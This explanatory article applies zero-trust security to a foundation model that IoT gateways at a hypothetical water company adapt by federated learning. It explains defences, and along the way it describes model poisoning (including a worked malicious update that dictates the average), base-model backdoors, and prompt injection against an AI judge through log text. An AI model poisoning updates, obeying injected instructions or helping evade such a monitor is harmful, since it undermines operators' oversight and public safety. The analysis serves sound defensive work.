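# Zero-trust security for foundation models shared across Internet-of-Things devices

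## Background: zero trust, federated learning and connected devices

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that does not grant a user, device or program access merely because of its network location or an earlier check. Companies adopted it to protect office systems such as payroll databases and internal websites. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of sensors, controllers and small computers that connect physical equipment to networks. These devices are harder to protect than office systems because they are physically exposed and often belong to different organisations. They can now also share a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. *Zero-Trust Foundation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining zero trust with foundation models under four security principles, including least privilege and the analysis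 of device behaviour.

For example, a hypothetical water company and its contractors run 1,000 pump stations. Each station has a gateway, a small computer that collects readings from the pumps and sends them over the network. The gateways jointly adapt a shared model that diagnoses faults. Given a vibration trace and a few lines of log, the model returns a likely cause, such as a worn bearing or a blocked inlet, and a technician decides what to do. A cloud provider operates the aggregator, the server that combines the gateways' contributions into the next version of the model. A second server holds the current version and answers queries. The contractors compete for work, the company can see only some of what they do, and neither the company nor the contractors can inspect the cloud provider's machines.

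### Perimeter security and its failure

Perimeter security places an organisation's defences at the boundary of its network. A firewall filters the traffic that crosses the boundary. Remote staff connect through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel that in effect places their laptops inside the network. Anyone who has got in and logged on can typically reach many systems, because each system treats traffic from an internal address as trustworthy.

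The arrangement blocks many attacks from the internet, but it fails once an attacker controls a single machine on the inside. Suppose a technician at the water company opens an infected attachment. The technician's laptop sits behind the firewall, so the attacker's traffic comes from an address that the file server, the billing system and the pump-station gateways all accept. The attacker copies passwords from the laptop, logs on to the next machine and repeats the process, which security engineers call lateral movement. Even a working firewall doesn't stop this, because none of the traffic has to cross it.

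### From Forrester to NIST

Doubts about relying on a network perimeter predate the term "zero trust" in its present sense. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a security group, was already publicising the case against trusting machines because of their network location. The term caught on through Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, whose *No More Chewy Centers* (2010) criticised an old security motto that a network should be like a sweet with a hard shell and a soft centre.

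Kindervag's main example was an insider, Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the big American credit bureaus. The job gave him access to clients' passwords and subscription codes, and a crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He programmed a laptop so that his partners could download reports automatically, and the downloads continued for two years after he left the job. Ford Motor Credit, a customer of the bureaus, discovered the theft after checking its bills and hearing complaints from victims; the bureaus themselves never noticed. The thieves took about 30,000 identities and caused direct losses of at least $2.7 million. A stronger firewall would not have stopped them, but passwords that expired when Cummings left might have. Kindervag drew three rules from such cases: to secure every connection wherever it originates,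 to give each user the least access the work requires, and to inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic.

Google meanwhile was rebuilding its own network along similar lines. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the BeyondCorp project to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, announced the central decision to remove the privileged internal network and move the company's applications onto the open internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, described the system that then controlled access to those applications. An inventory service tracked the state of Google's devices, taking in about three million changes a day from more than 15 data sources. A second program used these records to assign each device to a trust tier, and each application required a minimum tier. A laptop without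 a critical security patch could reach only the services that would repair it, and a device known to be lost or stolen had no access.

Google identified its devices by digital certificates, but Osborn and colleagues thought that installing and maintaining certificates on IoT devices might be infeasible. They suggested handling such devices as exceptions, in a tier of their own. So the best-known early deployment of zero trust left largely unresolved how to handle IoT devices, such as those in pump stations, which a water company would care about most.

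The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the idea into a reference document, Special Publication 800-207. In it, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust as a set of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request while treating the network as already compromised. They give seven tenets, which in plain words run as follows:

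1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect, and small devices that merely send in readings are part of the picture.
2. All communication needs protection. A request from the organisation's own building must meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Permission covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Access to one system does not open another.
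4. A changeable policy governs access. It takes account of who is asking, the state of the device and its software, and circumstances such as the hour or unusual behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device it owns or works with, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access, and the organisation repeats them as the session goes on.
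7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues present these tenets as an ideal that few organisations will meet in full. They apply the tenets within an organisation and between partner organisations, but not to anonymous members of the public, so the water company's contractors fall within their scope.

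### One request, step by step

When the gateway at one station tries to send a vibration trace to the shared model, two components control its access. The policy decision point determines whether to allow the connection, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in front of the model server, opens or closes it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which turns that decision into instructions.

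1. The gateway sends its request to the enforcement point, since it has no other route to the model server.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the policy administrator, which hands it to the policy engine.
3. The engine assembles the evidence: the identity behind the credential, the gateway's software version and patch level, the minimum requirements for using the model, the gateway's earlier requests, and current reports of attacks. It approves or refuses, and logs the result.
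4. After an approval, the administrator issues a credential for this session alone and configures the enforcement point to open a path.
5. The trace goes in and the diagnosis comes back. The enforcement point monitors the connection, and the administrator shuts it when the work is finished, when the time limit passes or when an alarm arrives.

The policy engine can require a request to pass every item on a checklist, or it can compute a score and compare it with a threshold. It can also evaluate each request by itself or against the sender's history. Rose and colleagues prefer using history, and give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. The officer may legitimately open each record, so only a check that counts them will detect a day when the total passes 100. The same applies to a gateway that usually sends a dozen queries and suddenly sends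 thousands.

The enforcement point should also sit directly in front of the model, because it cannot act on anything that happens behind it. Rose and colleagues call the area behind it an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport's departure area, where everyone is treated as safe because everyone has passed the same screening. An enforcement point at the edge of the company's data centre would leave the model server exposed to every other machine in the building.

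This design makes the decision point the most valuable target in the system. An administrator who can edit its rules can let anyone in, and an attacker who knocks it offline can stop all access.

### Foundation models and adapters

Adapting a foundation model usually means adjusting all its parameters, the numbers set during training. A pump-station gateway has far too little memory to do this with a large model. *EdgeFlowerTune* (2026), a benchmark for training on small devices at the edge of the network, rules out models with several billion parameters on typical hardware and uses three models with 270 million to 1 billion parameters. Even these may be too large for some devices. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that many edge devices cannot store or process an entire language model and have to split it with other devices.

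Adapters reduce the burden. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) names as the most widely used method of its class. A model consists largely of matrices of parameters. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learns a change to it in the form

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. As *Thermo-FL* (2026) puts the underlying assumption, the changes that adaptation requires lie in a space of few dimensions, so two thin matrices can express them. When the model runs, it adds the product $BA$, multiplied by a fixed constant, to $W_0$. The saving is easy to work out. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has 1,048,576 entries, while an adapter of rank 8 for it has $8 \times (1{,}024 + 1{,}024)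 = 16{,}384$, or one sixty-fourth as many. The gateway still has to hold the frozen matrix and compute with it, but it trains and transmits only the adapter.

### Federated averaging

Federated learning is training in which devices keep their data and send only changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for mobile phones, along with the algorithm called federated averaging. *FDA-Opt* (2025) still describes that algorithm as the most widely used. Its rule is

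$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k p_k \Delta_k .$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters at the start of round $t$ (in the water company's case, those of the adapter). The update $\Delta_k$ is device $k$'s parameters after local training minus those it started with. The weight $p_k$ is the device's share of the training examples used in the round, so the weights of the participating devices add up to 1.

In each round at the water company, the aggregator invites 130 gateways and waits for 100 replies. This follows *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which selects 1.3 times as many devices as it needs because some will drop out. The aggregator sends each gateway the current adapter; the gateways already have the frozen base model. Each gateway trains the adapter on its own fault records by having the model predict the next piece of text in a record and adjusting $A$ and $B$ to reduce the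 error. *CARE-FL* (2026) trains its adapters with the same objective. The gateway then subtracts the old adapter from the new one and uploads the difference, along with the number of records it used. Once 100 replies have arrived, the aggregator applies the rule and the next round can begin.

For example, if three gateways hold 500, 300 and 200 records, their updates get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If one parameter is 0.40 and their updates to it are +0.10, −0.02 and +0.05, the weighted sum is 0.050 − 0.006 + 0.010 = 0.054, and the parameter becomes 0.454.

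McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a poor network when training had begun from different random parameters, but one better than either when both had begun from the same parameters. Federated averaging therefore restarts every device from a common model in each round. Averaging an adapter's two factors, $B$ and $A$, separately introduces an error, because the product of the averages is generally not the average of the products. If one gateway has $B = A = 1$ and another has $B = A = 3$, the average of the products is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. *RW-LoRA* (2026) lists several methods that differ mainly in how they combine adapters, including one that adds a correction to make the average exact. Gateways may also use different ranks to suit their memory, and *RBLA+* (2026) addresses how a server can combine adapters of unequal size.

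The rule is open to abuse because it puts no limit on the size of an update and accepts each device's own record count. If the third gateway above claimed 9,200 records instead of 200, its weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.92. McMahan and colleagues knew that real devices might send corrupted updates but considered this beyond the scope of their work.

### What sets the devices apart

The phones that McMahan and colleagues had in mind would train a model while fully charged, plugged in and on free wi-fi, and their owners kept them close. A pump-station gateway may instead run on a small power budget over a patchy mobile link, in a roadside cabinet that is easy to break into. Li and colleagues describe IoT devices in general as varied in type, intermittently connected and often physically exposed. Intermittent connections are a particular problem for zero trust, because a decision point cannot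 keep re-checking a device it cannot reach, and a gateway that stops responding may be either faulty or stolen.

The equipment's age is a further difficulty. The pumps and their controllers are operational technology, programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. According to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner departments, such equipment stays in use for decades. It runs almost constantly, which leaves few chances to install patches, and even a routine security scan can knock an old device offline. Most of these networks run without authentication or encryption. After twenty years of purchases, a water company is likely to own equipment from many manufacturers, some of it using proprietary protocols that standard security tools cannot read.

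CISA concludes that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to such equipment is neither reasonable nor feasible. It recommends compensating controls around devices that cannot protect themselves, such as a hardened entry point that authenticates users on behalf of an old network. It also insists on emergency access that no security rule can block, since locking out an operator may endanger the public. CISA tries to limit this exception to "never trust, always verify" with short-lived emergency accounts and strict auditing.

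### Who might attack the pump stations

A thief who takes a gateway gets its keys, its copy of the model and any fault records it stores. The thief may want to sell the model, or to keep the gateway running and use its identity to get into the company's network. Google's rule of refusing any device known to be stolen helps only after someone reports the theft, which could take weeks at a remote station.

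The dishonest contractor, like Philip Cummings, has valid accounts and good reasons to be on the system. It could train the model on false records, a form of poisoning, so that the model overlooks faults the contractor's own crews caused or recommends a new pump where a repair would do. It might also want to learn how often its rivals' stations break down before the next contract comes up. Least privilege narrows what the contractor can reach, but its account is meant for sending updates, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider can still use whatever access an account properly has.

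In the basic form of federated averaging, the aggregator's operator receives every update, and an update can carry traces of the data behind it. The operator, or one of its employees, may want to use those traces to learn about the stations, or to copy the finished adapter. A malicious operator could send an altered adapter to the whole fleet. McMahan and colleagues stated that their method still requires some trust in the server.

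An outsider begins with no credentials and may be after money, the model itself or the water supply. CISA describes how Volt Typhoon intruders take login credentials from an office network, and how accounts shared between the office and the plant can then let an attacker move from one to the other. At the water company, the outsider's easiest course may be to gain the same access as one of the other attackers, by stealing a gateway, bribing a contractor's technician or breaking into the cloud provider.

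## What zero trust means when the shared resource is a model

An accepted update to a shared model changes the answers that all 1,000 pump stations receive, so one contractor's properly authorised update affects its rivals' equipment. In the office systems that zero trust first protected, by contrast, a clerk who reads a payroll record doesn't change it. The model's parameters also blend what it has learned from everyone's fault records, so the company can't easily let a contractor query only part of that knowledge.

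### The proposal for zero-trust foundation models

Li and colleagues use the term "zero-trust foundation model" for a model whose design, training and use all follow zero-trust principles. They released a first version of their proposal in May 2025 and published it in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* that November. The proposal combines a survey with a framework and includes no new experiments. Its performance figures come from other researchers' systems, many of which controlled access to ordinary devices and accounts. For example, one smart-home prototype re-evaluated permissions in under 10 milliseconds. This suggests repeated checks can be fast, but it isn't evidence that a model adapted under such checks resists poisoning.

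The table applies each of the framework's four principles to the water company and lists the attacks and difficulties that Li and colleagues associate with that principle. A backdoor, in the first row, is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

| Principle | What the water company might do | Attacks it targets | Difficulty on IoT devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Let a gateway query the model and send one update per round, but not fetch other gateways' updates | Movement from machine to machine, escalation of privileges, persistent backdoors | Devices vary too much for one uniform policy |
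| Continuous verification | Re-check a gateway's identity and software during a session | Impersonation, session hijacking, stolen credentials | Constant monitoring burdens small devices and may delay urgent work |
| Data confidentiality and integrity | Encrypt updates and detect tampering | Inference about training data, copying of the model, tampering, poisoning | Encryption takes computing time, and keys are hard to manage |
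| Behavioural analytics | Compare each gateway's conduct with its past conduct | Insiders, evasion of detectors | False alarms, and loss of privacy through tracking |

The weakest match in the table is between integrity and poisoning. An integrity check can show that an update arrived as the gateway sent it, but if a contractor trained on false fault records, the poisoned update will also arrive intact and pass the check.

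In the journal version, Li and colleagues join the principles in a feedback loop. When a gateway suddenly sends far more queries than usual, behavioural analytics flags the change and the policy engine requires fresh evidence of the gateway's software. Until that evidence arrives, the gateway keeps only the permissions it needs to report faults. The loop depends heavily on the accuracy of the alarm. Li and colleagues note that an attacker may behave well for a while before striking. False alarms matter too. A flood could make hundreds of honest gateways behave oddly on the same night, and the loop would then restrict them just when the company most needed their diagnoses.

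To put the principles into practice, Li and colleagues propose six technical components:

- authentication and authorisation of devices;
- secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the aggregator the sum of the updates but no single one;
- anomaly detection;
- blockchains, which are shared records that no single party can quietly alter;
- trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas whose contents are meant to be hidden even from the machine's operator;
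- encrypted communication.

Li and colleagues map every component to all four principles, which makes the components look more compatible than they are. For instance, secure aggregation hides the individual updates that an anomaly detector would examine. Strong cryptography also places a heavy load on low-power devices, and zero trust adds to it with frequent re-authentication, a problem that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

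### The model as protected resource and as judge

Li and colleagues treat the foundation model both as something to protect from theft and corruption and as a tool that helps decide who gets access. In their example, a smart thermostat starts sending large volumes of encrypted data at odd hours. A model that had learned the thermostat's normal behaviour could spot the change, isolate the device and alert an administrator. It could also draft the security policy for each device that joins the network.

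At the water company, such a judge would read the gateways' logs and traffic and pass a risk score to the policy engine. An attacker who can't forge a credential may instead try to manipulate the judge through the logs and traffic it reads. Li and colleagues observe that carefully crafted inputs can fool both intrusion detectors and foundation models. One attack they survey targets a detector that represents an IoT network as a graph of connected devices. Small changes to the graph cause the detector to classify malicious activity as harmless.

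A judge built on a language model may also follow instructions hidden in the material it assesses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes how a phishing email could contain text that causes an email-monitoring AI agent to download malware. Pump-station logs also contain free text, so a thief who controls a gateway could add a line stating that head office has approved tonight's unusual traffic.

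The worst arrangement would use the same shared model to diagnose pumps and to assess gateways. A contractor could then submit updates that make the model slightly less likely to flag the contractor's own conduct. Once the aggregator averages those updates into the next version, the contractor could get away with a little more in the following round. Using a separate model to assess gateways breaks this loop, but that model's training data, supplier and operator would need checking too.

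So the company has to verify the judge much as it verifies a gateway. It needs to know which version is running and who approved it. The company can test a new version on a fixed set of past cases, including known attacks, before deploying it. Li and colleagues also propose audit trails and explanations for each decision, though they concede that behavioural models are opaque and that explanations may slow decisions down. An explanation the judge generates is also weak evidence, since anything that corrupted the decision may have corrupted the explanation too.

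A sensible limit is to let the judge only tighten access. Fixed rules set the most that any gateway may do, and the judge can refuse a request or ask for more evidence. If an attacker tricks the judge into being too lenient, the fixed rules still apply. An attacker could still trick the judge into locking out legitimate gateways, which could be serious at a water company.

### Three readings of "never trust"

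The zero-trust motto is "never trust, always verify". People use its first half for three claims of very different strength.

The modest claim behind BeyondCorp is that a request should get **no trust from network location**. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) describes the project's design principles as having eliminated network-based trust from Google's internal networks. The water company can meet this standard by giving requests from its own building no advantage over requests from outside. The infected laptop from the earlier example then gains nothing by being behind the firewall. This does not stop a stolen gateway or a dishonest contractor, because the gateway has a valid key and the contractor has a proper account.

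**Trust requires current evidence.** IBM's *What is zero trust?* requires users to authenticate and obtain authorisation whenever they connect to a new resource, and the NIST architecture by Rose and colleagues also repeats the checks during a session. Suppose the water company re-checks each gateway hourly. A thief who alters the gateway's software just after a check may have nearly an hour before the next check fails. A shorter interval would help, but a station whose mobile link drops for three hours already misses three checks. If the company counts a missed check as a failure, it shuts out uncompromised stations in bad weather, but ignoring missed checks lets a thief avoid them by cutting the link.

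This standard is demanding but achievable, though only for what the evidence covers. A thief who keeps the gateway running and doesn't change its software may pass every check. A contractor whose gateway runs exactly the approved program on invented fault records may also pass.

Zero trust means that trust must rest on current evidence, though slogans often suggest it means no trust at all. In the Expert Insights interview *How Google Cloud Is Helping Organizations To Embrace Zero Trust*, Knudsen of Google Cloud defines the concept as "trust nothing, verify everything", but goes on to explain that trust has to be established by several mechanisms and then continuously verified.

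No system can do without trust altogether. To verify a gateway, the company needs a piece of evidence, a program that checks it and a rule for what counts as good enough. Each of these could be false or faulty, so each needs verifying, and that takes further evidence, programs and rules. The chain either goes on forever, runs in a circle or stops at something the company accepts without checking. Any working design stops somewhere. For the pump stations, it would stop at most of the following:

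- **Chip makers.** A gateway may keep its key in a security chip, and a TEE depends on the processor around it. A manufacturer that leaks keys lets an attacker produce genuine-looking evidence for a fake device. Researchers have also broken trusted hardware without the maker's help.
- **Certificate issuers.** An issuer vouches that a given key belongs to, say, station 412. If someone deceives or bribes the issuer, the company will authenticate a station that doesn't exist.
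- **Policy authors and administrators.** The policy engine applies whatever rules they write, including careless or corrupt ones.
- **Software authors.** Someone wrote the policy engine, the aggregator and the encryption library, and few water companies could inspect all that code.
- **The supplier of the base model.** The gateways have no practical way to tell whether the frozen model beneath their adapter already contains a backdoor.
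- **An honest majority, or a substitute for one.** Many rules for limiting bad updates assume that most contributors are honest. The median of five numbers stays within the honest range if two contributors lie, but three liars acting together can put it anywhere. Li and colleagues describe an alternative, FLTrust, in which the server judges updates against a small clean dataset. That removes the need for a majority, but the company must then trust whoever assembled the dataset.
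- **Sensors and the people near them.** If someone moves a vibration sensor to a healthy pump, a perfectly secure gateway will sign false readings.
- **Mathematical assumptions.** Digital signatures and encryption protect the system only while nobody can break them with the computing power available.

The company can spread these risks, for instance by requiring two administrators to approve every policy change, or by not letting the firm that runs the aggregator issue certificates. An attacker then has to corrupt two parties instead of one. This is worthwhile, but the company still relies on trust, now divided between two parties. "Never trust" makes most sense as a demand for current evidence and an honest list of what that evidence rests on.

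### How zero trust differs from related ideas

Li and colleagues draw on several older fields of security, each of which addresses a different failure. It is easy to mistake one of them for zero trust.

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of machines to produce a correct result even when some members behave arbitrarily, including by lying. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Standard protocols for replicated servers need at least $3f + 1$ servers to survive $f$ faulty ones, so four servers can tolerate one liar. Access checks don't give this kind of protection. In the earlier example of federated averaging, the third gateway had a weight of 0.2, and the other two together moved a parameter by 0.044. If the third gateway wants the total change to be −1, it sends

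$$\frac{-1 - 0.044}{0.2} = -5.22 .$$

The gateway still dictates the result even if it has a valid certificate, current software and permission to send updates. Li and colleagues cite a proof that the usual weighted combinations can't withstand even one such device. Conversely, a company that combines updates by a robust rule can tolerate false ones, but its model can still be stolen if any machine on its internal network can download the adapter. For this reason, Li and colleagues suggest combining Byzantine-robust methods with authentication and monitoring of contributors.

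A blockchain or similar ledger is called "trustless" because many parties hold copies and add entries by an agreed procedure, so nobody has to trust a single record-keeper. Li and colleagues would use one to log model updates, access decisions and devices' reputations. If a thief signs an update with a stolen gateway's key, a ledger that checks only signatures will accept and preserve the entry, whereas a zero-trust policy engine might refuse it because the gateway's software is out of date or its behaviour has changed. Conversely, if the water company ran an excellent policy engine but kept its log in an ordinary database, the contractors would have to trust the company not to rewrite the log, which is the problem a ledger addresses. Even with a ledger, the parties have to trust most of the record-keepers and the people who wrote its software.

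Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it, typically inside a TEE. The water company might have the cloud provider run the aggregator this way so that the provider's staff can't read the updates. The aggregator would still not be zero trust if it accepted updates from any address inside the company's network. A strict policy engine in front of an ordinary server would check each update before accepting it, but the provider's staff could then read every approved update in memory.

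Defence in depth means placing several protections in an attacker's way so that the failure of one isn't fatal. A company with two firewalls, a virus scanner and a locked server room has depth, but it still relies on its perimeter if every system inside trusts requests from internal addresses. A company could also have zero trust with little depth if it checked every request rigorously at one decision point but had no other protection against a corrupt administrator.

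### Whether AI calls for a successor to zero trust

In 2026 several security writers argued that AI had outgrown zero trust, including Andrews (2026) in *In the age of AI-based threats, zero-trust is no longer enough*. Others wanted to extend it. Duby (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Boundaries of Zero Trust*, wanted security teams to apply zero-trust principles to data, models and AI agents as well as to users and devices. Toledano (2026), in *Why 'never trust, always verify*, called for continuous verification of what agents do after they log in.

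The most developed version is Google's *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a proposed successor to BeyondCorp. Valente and Zalewski argue that BeyondCorp assumed users were people working at human speed and that access would be granted per application. AI agents make far more requests than people do, and an agent often inherits all the permissions of the person it works for, including ones it doesn't need. Beyond Zero therefore makes a separate access decision for each action on each piece of data.

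Their main example is SalesGenie, an imaginary agent with permission to read sales reports, which tries to open a confidential strategy document:

1. Under BeyondCorp, the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid credentials on an authorised machine, and the request succeeds.
2. Under Beyond Zero, the system also looks up the employee's work, which covers only financial-services clients in one region, and a risk score that recent odd requests have raised.
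3. It finds that normally only the strategy and finance teams open the document, and that a fixed policy demands a matching work assignment.
4. It issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that the agent's request was intended, and must then get approval from the team that owns the document.
5. If the employee fails the challenges and a slower analysis of recent activity looks suspicious, the system withdraws access, usually without human review.

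Much of this reasoning has to happen in advance, because a user won't wait while an AI model reads personnel files. Valente and Zalewski have the system prepare facts such as a document's sensitivity beforehand, apply quick checks when a request arrives, and leave complicated patterns, such as an employee opening 500% more files than colleagues do, to a slower analysis.

There is little evidence so far that this works. Google's announcement, *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), reports that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva quoted in InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), calls the paper aspirational and warns ordinary companies against imitating Google. Those companies would depend on software vendors to let customers control individual actions, which many products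 may not yet allow.

The opposing view is that existing principles are enough. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents. According to CyberScoop, its central message is that agents don't require an entirely new security discipline and that organisations should apply zero trust, defence in depth and least privilege to them. CISA (2026), announcing the guidance, listed privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability among the risks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Existing principles may therefore be enough partly because the agencies would keep agents away from the hardest cases.

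The agencies have the better argument about the principles. The third NIST tenet already limits each permission to one resource for one session. A policy that let SalesGenie open a strategy document because it could read sales reports would break that tenet, so the example shows a coarse implementation more than a gap in zero trust. Applying zero trust to software is not new either. Google Cloud's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd* describes how Google extended it from employees to its production programs, in a model published in 2019. Adkins and Ramamoorthy themselves present Beyond Zero as an extension of zero trust into authorisation.

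Letting AI take part in access decisions is more contentious. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objects that zero trust is deterministic and AI isn't, and calls non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea". This overstates the contrast a little, since Rose and colleagues already allowed policy engines to use scores and behavioural history. But an engineer can test a fixed formula far more thoroughly than a model that interprets intent. Valente and Zalewski answer with a "floor" of static rules beneath the AI's decisions. They also envisage the AI eventually waiving some checks, such as a touch of a security key, when a person appears at their usual time and place. An attacker who had studied the victim's routine would then face fewer checks, so the AI should be allowed to add requirements but not remove them.

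The challenges in Beyond Zero transfer poorly to pump stations, because nobody is there at night to touch a security key or take a selfie. The company would have to request a fresh signed report on the gateway's software or send out an engineer instead. Authorising individual actions transfers well. Instead of giving a gateway general permission to send updates, the company could let it send one update, in the current round only, trained from the current adapter and below a set size. Fixed rules can check all of those conditions, but not whether the fault records behind the update were true. The size limit alone would stop the −5.22 in the example above.

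## Device identity and authentication

The company can enforce a limit of one update per gateway in each round only if it can tell its gateways apart. Otherwise a contractor could send fifty updates under fifty names. Identification is a claim, such as "this is the gateway at station 412". Authentication tests that claim against evidence, usually a cryptographic key that only that gateway should hold. A serial number printed on the case can identify a gateway but can't authenticate it, because anyone can read the number. Authorisation determines what the gateway may then do, so an authenticated gateway may still lack permission to send an update this week.

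### From the factory to the pump station

A gateway's identity starts with a pair of keys generated by a security chip on its circuit board. The private key produces digital signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. The chip signs data on request but has no command for releasing the private key, so a valid signature shows that the chip produced it. Someone who steals the gateway can make it sign data, but can't copy the key without a laboratory attack on the chip. If the manufacturer instead stored the key in ordinary flash memory, the thief can copy it and use it to impersonate the gateway from many other computers.

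The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the gateway's public key to its serial number. Under IEEE standard 802.1AR, this is an initial device identifier, and it can have an expiry date of 31 December 9999 because nobody knows how long a device will last. The certificate shows who made the gateway but not who owns it now, and it stays valid if the gateway is stolen.

When a technician first plugs the gateway in, the company needs to know that the device is genuine, and the gateway needs some way to recognise its owner's network before it accepts software from it. Watsen, Farrer and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Secure Zero Touch Provisioning (SZTP)*, a standard also known as RFC 8572, address this for networking devices that start up in their factory state. In outline:

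1. The gateway looks for instructions on a memory stick, on the local network or at a server whose address the manufacturer built in.
2. If it has no reason to trust the source, the instructions must come with an owner certificate and an ownership voucher. The manufacturer signs the voucher, which links the gateway's serial number to the water company.
3. The gateway checks the voucher with a manufacturer's key installed at the factory. It then checks that the owner certificate matches the voucher and that the owner signed the instructions.
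4. It installs the software, applies its first settings and reports the result.

A thief who intercepts the parcel has no voucher, so can't use this procedure to attach the gateway to another network. Theft from the roadside cabinet is harder to deal with, because the thief may be able to reset the gateway to its factory state and onboard it again with the manufacturer's certificate still valid. The company therefore has to remove stolen serial numbers from its list of expected devices. Watsen and colleagues also list greater reliance on manufacturers and the device's clock as security considerations. A gateway with the wrong date can't tell whether a certificate has expired.

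An alternative, BRSKI (RFC 8995, published in 2021), normally fetches the voucher when the gateway joins the network. A company server requests it from the manufacturer's online service, and the manufacturer logs the request. The log can expose someone else's attempt to claim the gateway. But the manufacturer also learns when its customers put equipment into service, and a spare gateway may be useless if the manufacturer has closed the service by the time the company needs it. With SZTP, the company can collect vouchers when it buys the equipment and store them, which is probably better for equipment that stays in use for decades.

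The gateway then creates a second key pair and asks the company to certify it. RFC 9646 (2024), an extension to SZTP, lets the gateway send this request during onboarding. The resulting operator certificate ties the new key to station 412 and might last 28 days. It shows that the company enrolled this key for that station, but not that the gateway is still there.

### Mutual TLS, renewal and revocation

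Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects web traffic. On an ordinary website only the server authenticates itself. In mutual TLS both sides do. With version 1.3, a connection from the gateway to the model server goes as follows:

1. The gateway sends a random number and its half of a temporary key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own random number and its half. Both machines compute the same secret and encrypt everything after this point.
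3. The server sends its certificate and a signature over the messages so far, and requests a certificate from the gateway.
4. The gateway checks both, then sends its operator certificate and its own signature over the messages.
5. The server checks the signature, the certificate's issuer and expiry date, and whether the company has revoked it.

Each handshake uses new random numbers, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a recording of an earlier one. The gateway's signature shows that someone with access to the private key is taking part in the current handshake, but that person may be a thief who has kept the gateway running or a dishonest contractor.

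The company cuts off the thief by revoking the stolen gateway's certificate. With 1,000 gateways and one enforcement point, it can simply keep a list of revoked certificates and check it at every connection. Getting such a list to the gateways is harder. They need it to reject stolen server certificates, but they may be offline for days. Short certificate lifetimes help, but they limit how long a gateway can stay offline. Suppose each certificate lasts $L$ days and gateways renew when half that time remains. A gateway can then always survive an outage of $L/2$ days, but a machine without the current list may accept a stolen certificate for up to $L$ days. To tolerate two-week outages, the company needs $L = 28$, which gives the thief up to four weeks. The renewal service must also check theft reports, because if it checks only the old certificate, it will keep renewing a stolen gateway's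 certificate indefinitely.

How long authentication takes depends heavily on the device. Sethi, Arkko and colleagues, in RFC 8387 (2018), timed public-key cryptography on an 8-bit Arduino board with 8 kilobytes of working memory. A single private-key operation with 2,048-bit RSA, an older signature method, took nearly half an hour. A signature based on a 192-bit elliptic curve took a few seconds. A handshake needs several such operations, so even the faster method causes long delays if the board has to reconnect for every reading. A gateway that can train an adapter has a much faster processor and can keep one connection open for many messages.

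Some vibration sensors lack the computing power even for elliptic-curve signatures. If a sensor can hold a secret key shared with its gateway, it can attach a short authentication code to each reading, which takes much less computation than a signature. If it can't, the gateway can only record that a reading arrived on a particular wire. In both cases the gateway signs the readings and passes them on, much as CISA's hardened entry points act for old equipment. The company should trust such a reading no more than it trusts the gateway, because anyone who controls the gateway can forge readings from any sensor attached to it, or from sensors that don't exist.

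### Sybil attacks and fake clients

Faking sensors is a small-scale Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants. John Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which examines how a computer might check that two names belong to two different machines when computers know each other only through messages and no central authority vouches for them.

A computer could set each name a task that uses up a machine's resources, such as a hard computation. The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that machine's resources can support $\lfloor \rho \rfloor$ names ($\rho$ rounded down). The computer must also test all the names at the same time, or the attacker can pass the tests one after another with the same hardware and collect names without limit. Alternatively, the computer could accept any name that $q$ accepted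 names vouch for, but an attacker with $q$ accepted names can then use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

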